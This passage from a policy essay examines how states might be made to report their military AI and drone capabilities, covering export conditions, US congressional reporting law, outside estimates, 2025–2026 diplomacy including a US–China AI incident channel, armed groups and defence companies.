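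Exporting countries could sell drones only to buyers that report their military AI and drone capabilities, but a buyer refused by one drone maker can try another country or assemble simpler drones from commercial parts. Applying the same condition to jet engines might work better because fewer firms make them, but only if nearly all the countries where those firms are based took part.

The United States already controls access to many advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November, and that new American rules had tightened access through data centres abroad. But China was ordering few H200s, which U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed to its efforts to build its own chips, although he thought China was probably many years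 behind. China's weak demand for the H200 limits how much it would disclose in exchange for access.

The United States has not tried to make this trade. When it proposed an AI alert system to China in September, it kept chip controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Linking chip controls to reporting would be difficult in any case. American officials defend the controls as a way to keep China's armed forces from advancing, and an accurate Chinese report on those forces would not remove that reason.

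### Laws that make ministries report to parliament

A country can require reporting through national law without other governments' consent, and the United States has partly done so. Section 1066 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and the second is due at the end of December 2026. As the bill neared passage, DefenseScoop (2024) wrote that the reports would mainly list every such weapon that senior officials had approved for use under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, with the dates. Until then, officials had said little in public about which systems had been through this review.

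Each report after the first covers the period since the last one. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the Pentagon may add a classified annex. If the Pentagon put the most informative details there, Congress would know much more than the public or a foreign government. The law covers approvals and deployments, so it doesn't require a general account of how many drones the United States has or how well they work.

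The Pentagon should be able to compile the list fairly easily, because its directive requires tests and approvals that leave records. Another law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days. Legislative text listed in AGORA would also require the secretary of defence to report a waiver for an autonomous weapon within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

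Domestic reporting laws bind only the government that passes them. They are also most likely where legislators can defy a defence ministry, so they would reveal more about democracies than about their authoritarian rivals. A parliament could reduce this imbalance by making part of the reporting duty conditional. It might require the ministry to tell a closed committee how many long-range drones the country has, and to publish the number once a named rival had published its own. The ministry would have the figure ready, and the rival would know what information it could get by disclosing its own.

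### Publication by outsiders

Research institutes and journalists can publish estimates of a state's military capabilities without its permission. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London has issued *The Military Balance*, a country-by-country account of the world's armed forces, since 1959. Governments also publish accounts of each other's forces. In 1981 the Pentagon began publishing *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated survey of Soviet weapons. The Soviet government replied within months with a booklet about American forces.

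Outside figures can weaken a state's case for secrecy, as they did for the Soviet Union in the 1970s. In the early talks on limiting nuclear missiles, the Americans supplied the numbers for both sides because Soviet officials would not give their own. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had agreed to exchange data on its missiles and bombers, which gave away little because the Americans had already counted most of them.

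In the payoff model, outside estimates reduce both the cost of filing a return and the value of reading other states' returns. If the cost falls from 1 to 0.4 and the value from 3 to 2, the weight a state must give to next year for filing to be worthwhile drops from 33% to 20%. If the cost falls to 0.4 but the value falls to 1, the required weight rises to 40%, because the official returns would add little to the outside estimates.

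A country may also report its arsenal to stop its neighbours from overestimating it. Suppose outsiders know only that a country has between 2,000 and 10,000 attack drones, and its neighbour prepares for 6,000. If the true number is 3,000, the country can avoid provoking a build-up by reporting it, provided the neighbour can check. Once countries with fewer drones than expected have reported, neighbours will suspect those still silent of having more, which gives the silent countries with the smallest arsenals a reason to report too. This process stops when a country would rather have its neighbour overestimate its arsenal, as a weak state that fears invasion might.

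Outsiders can be wrong, and some have reasons to exaggerate. The Pentagon, for example, published *Soviet Military Power* while it was asking for larger budgets. Outsiders also can't see the software, for the same reasons that inspectors can't. But publication by outsiders is the only instrument discussed here that no government can veto.

### The diplomacy of 2025 and 2026

The UN General Assembly has come closest to stating the fear behind mandatory reporting. On 6 November 2025, its disarmament committee adopted a resolution that listed "miscalculations", an arms race and escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. The vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution asked the experts in Geneva to finish their work, with a view to future negotiations.

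The Assembly deals with military AI more broadly in a separate series of resolutions, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2024. In the first, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on the risks and opportunities, and in a 2025 follow-up it arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and neither series requires states to report their capabilities. Governments could describe their policies at the exchanges or choose not to attend.

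The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, are smaller and also produce only political commitments. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, while the United States and China declined. The document encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allowed. This was the summit's closest commitment to a reporting requirement, but the exception would let a government withhold whatever it liked. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared falling behind their adversaries.

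UNIDIR has had more success in bringing the major powers together. In the summer of 2026 it set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five permanent members of the Security Council. In October it launched a forum there on military uses of AI, as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The forum has no power to require reports, which may be one reason rivals were willing to pay for the centre. States could still use it to draft a common reporting form or agree on what counts as an incident.

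The United States and China have gone further on AI incidents. In New York on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security. He also said that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust and competition as the main obstacles.

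Six days later, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Yet in early October, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The risks he discussed were uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

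The channel will create a reporting duty if it obliges each government to tell the other about certain incidents, but the public statements do not establish that it will. They describe a way to communicate without specifying which incidents would require a message, how soon it would have to be sent, or what would happen if a government stayed silent. The channel does not cover drone numbers. The military memorandum could be more relevant, since a drone that strays over a warship is a matter for the two armed forces, but the short Chinese statement on it gave few details.

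In November, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one version of the promise he described, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in another, no "major military operation" should start without a human. A small autonomous drone strike could violate the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent mentioned no requirement for either side to report how it complies.

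Trump does not seem ready to extend such arrangements to other countries. At the same gathering, he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A bilateral channel is compatible with both positions.

Britain made the latest proposal on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would include disclosure of risks and incidents, along with independent checks. So far it is an aim for negotiations and requires no one to report. It would deal with AI in general, so military incidents might count only if the negotiators decided to include them. The G20 also works by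 consensus and does not normally make binding law.

### Armed groups

Most armed groups don't report to anyone. Geiss says that some already use AI to plan and carry out operations and to manage supplies, and the Red Cross warns that groups could acquire or modify autonomous weapons built to attack people. Even a complete set of state returns would leave out these capabilities. The returns would also give a group information about its enemy while the group disclosed nothing. A government fighting such a group therefore has good reason to refuse a public return, and even a confidential return could reach the group through a state friendly to it.

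Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of armed groups to accept something like a reporting duty. They signed pledges against anti-personnel mines that include promises to provide information and accept monitoring. Those groups were giving up a weapon and wanted recognition for it. A group that depended on drones would gain much less by declaring how many it had.

States could report indirectly on armed groups by declaring the drones and engines they had supplied, lost or captured. Other governments could then trace wreckage more easily. A government that secretly arms a group would lie or leave the entry blank, but a false declaration would at least give investigators a claim to disprove.

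If a country had to report its own drones but not those of an armed group it controlled, it could avoid reporting some by moving them to the group's depots. The form should therefore cover drones that a government owns, pays for or can order into use, whoever stores them. Proving that a government controls a group's drones would still be difficult, as the dispute over Iran's responsibility for the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia showed.

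### Companies

A drone maker may know how many aircraft it has delivered before the army does, and an AI supplier may be the only one that knows exactly when a model changed. Companies may also learn of incidents first. Bessent mentioned a case in which the Chinese AI model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. A government channel would be of limited use in such a case if the company that received the data had no duty to tell anyone.

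UNIDIR is drafting guidelines for responsible behaviour by the defence industry, but they will be voluntary. The European Union's AI Act provides for companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In both cases, the company or its government still decides whether to disclose the information that another country would want.

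The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger arrangement, in which members pass laws requiring private chemical plants to declare certain products and activities to a national office. The office sends the declarations to the treaty's organisation in The Hague, which can inspect many of the plants. A drone agreement could copy the declaration system even if states refused inspections. Engine makers would report sales to their own government, which would combine the figures in its national return.

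The system would work less well for AI. A company that supplies several armies may have promised each of them secrecy. If it is based abroad, the buyer's government may have no legal power over it beyond the contract. A company that expected to lose contracts by reporting problems might stop looking for them, so the law would have to penalise failing to investigate as well as failing to report.

### What could come first

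The first real reporting duty will probably cover incidents, because a warning about a system that is out of control helps both the sender and the recipient. The United States and China could agree during 2027 on a short list of events that each must report within hours, and the planned military memorandum could extend the list to drones and uncrewed ships. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026, which gives them an early chance to work out the details.

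At the same time, more parliaments could copy the American reporting duty without waiting for the Geneva talks. The UN Register's next review, due in 2027 and 2028, might lead some governments to include drones they build at home in their voluntary reports. The Geneva experts are supposed to finish in 2028. Their most likely contribution is a voluntary exchange of information on weapons reviews and testing, because that was already in their draft and would reveal little that a rival could use.

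A compulsory exchange of drone numbers would come last, if at all. It would probably begin between two countries that had just stopped fighting and were under outside pressure to accept it, as the Balkan states were in 1996. They could limit the exchange to long-range drones and keep the figures confidential. Tying the figures to a buffer zone or a cap on deployments would give each side a reason to want them. Other pairs of countries might copy the arrangement if it lasted a few years.

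There are good reasons to expect less than this. The proposed channel between Washington and Beijing may never be put into use, and even a working line does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The CCW's record is no better. At the same 2006 conference that agreed only to discuss cluster munitions, the parties failed to agree on a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines. In the United Nations record, an Austrian delegate complained that they had worked on it for five years.

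Past agreements often followed alarming events. The hotline came after the Cuban missile crisis, and the UN Register after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Drone warfare has already given governments similar cause for alarm. Russia has launched thousands of drones at Ukraine in a single week, and Iran has attacked its neighbours with thousands more, yet the main initiatives of 2026 deal with AI incidents and human control and leave out drone stocks. The countries doing most of the fighting could learn a great deal from each other's figures, but they have little reason to exchange them before the fighting stops.
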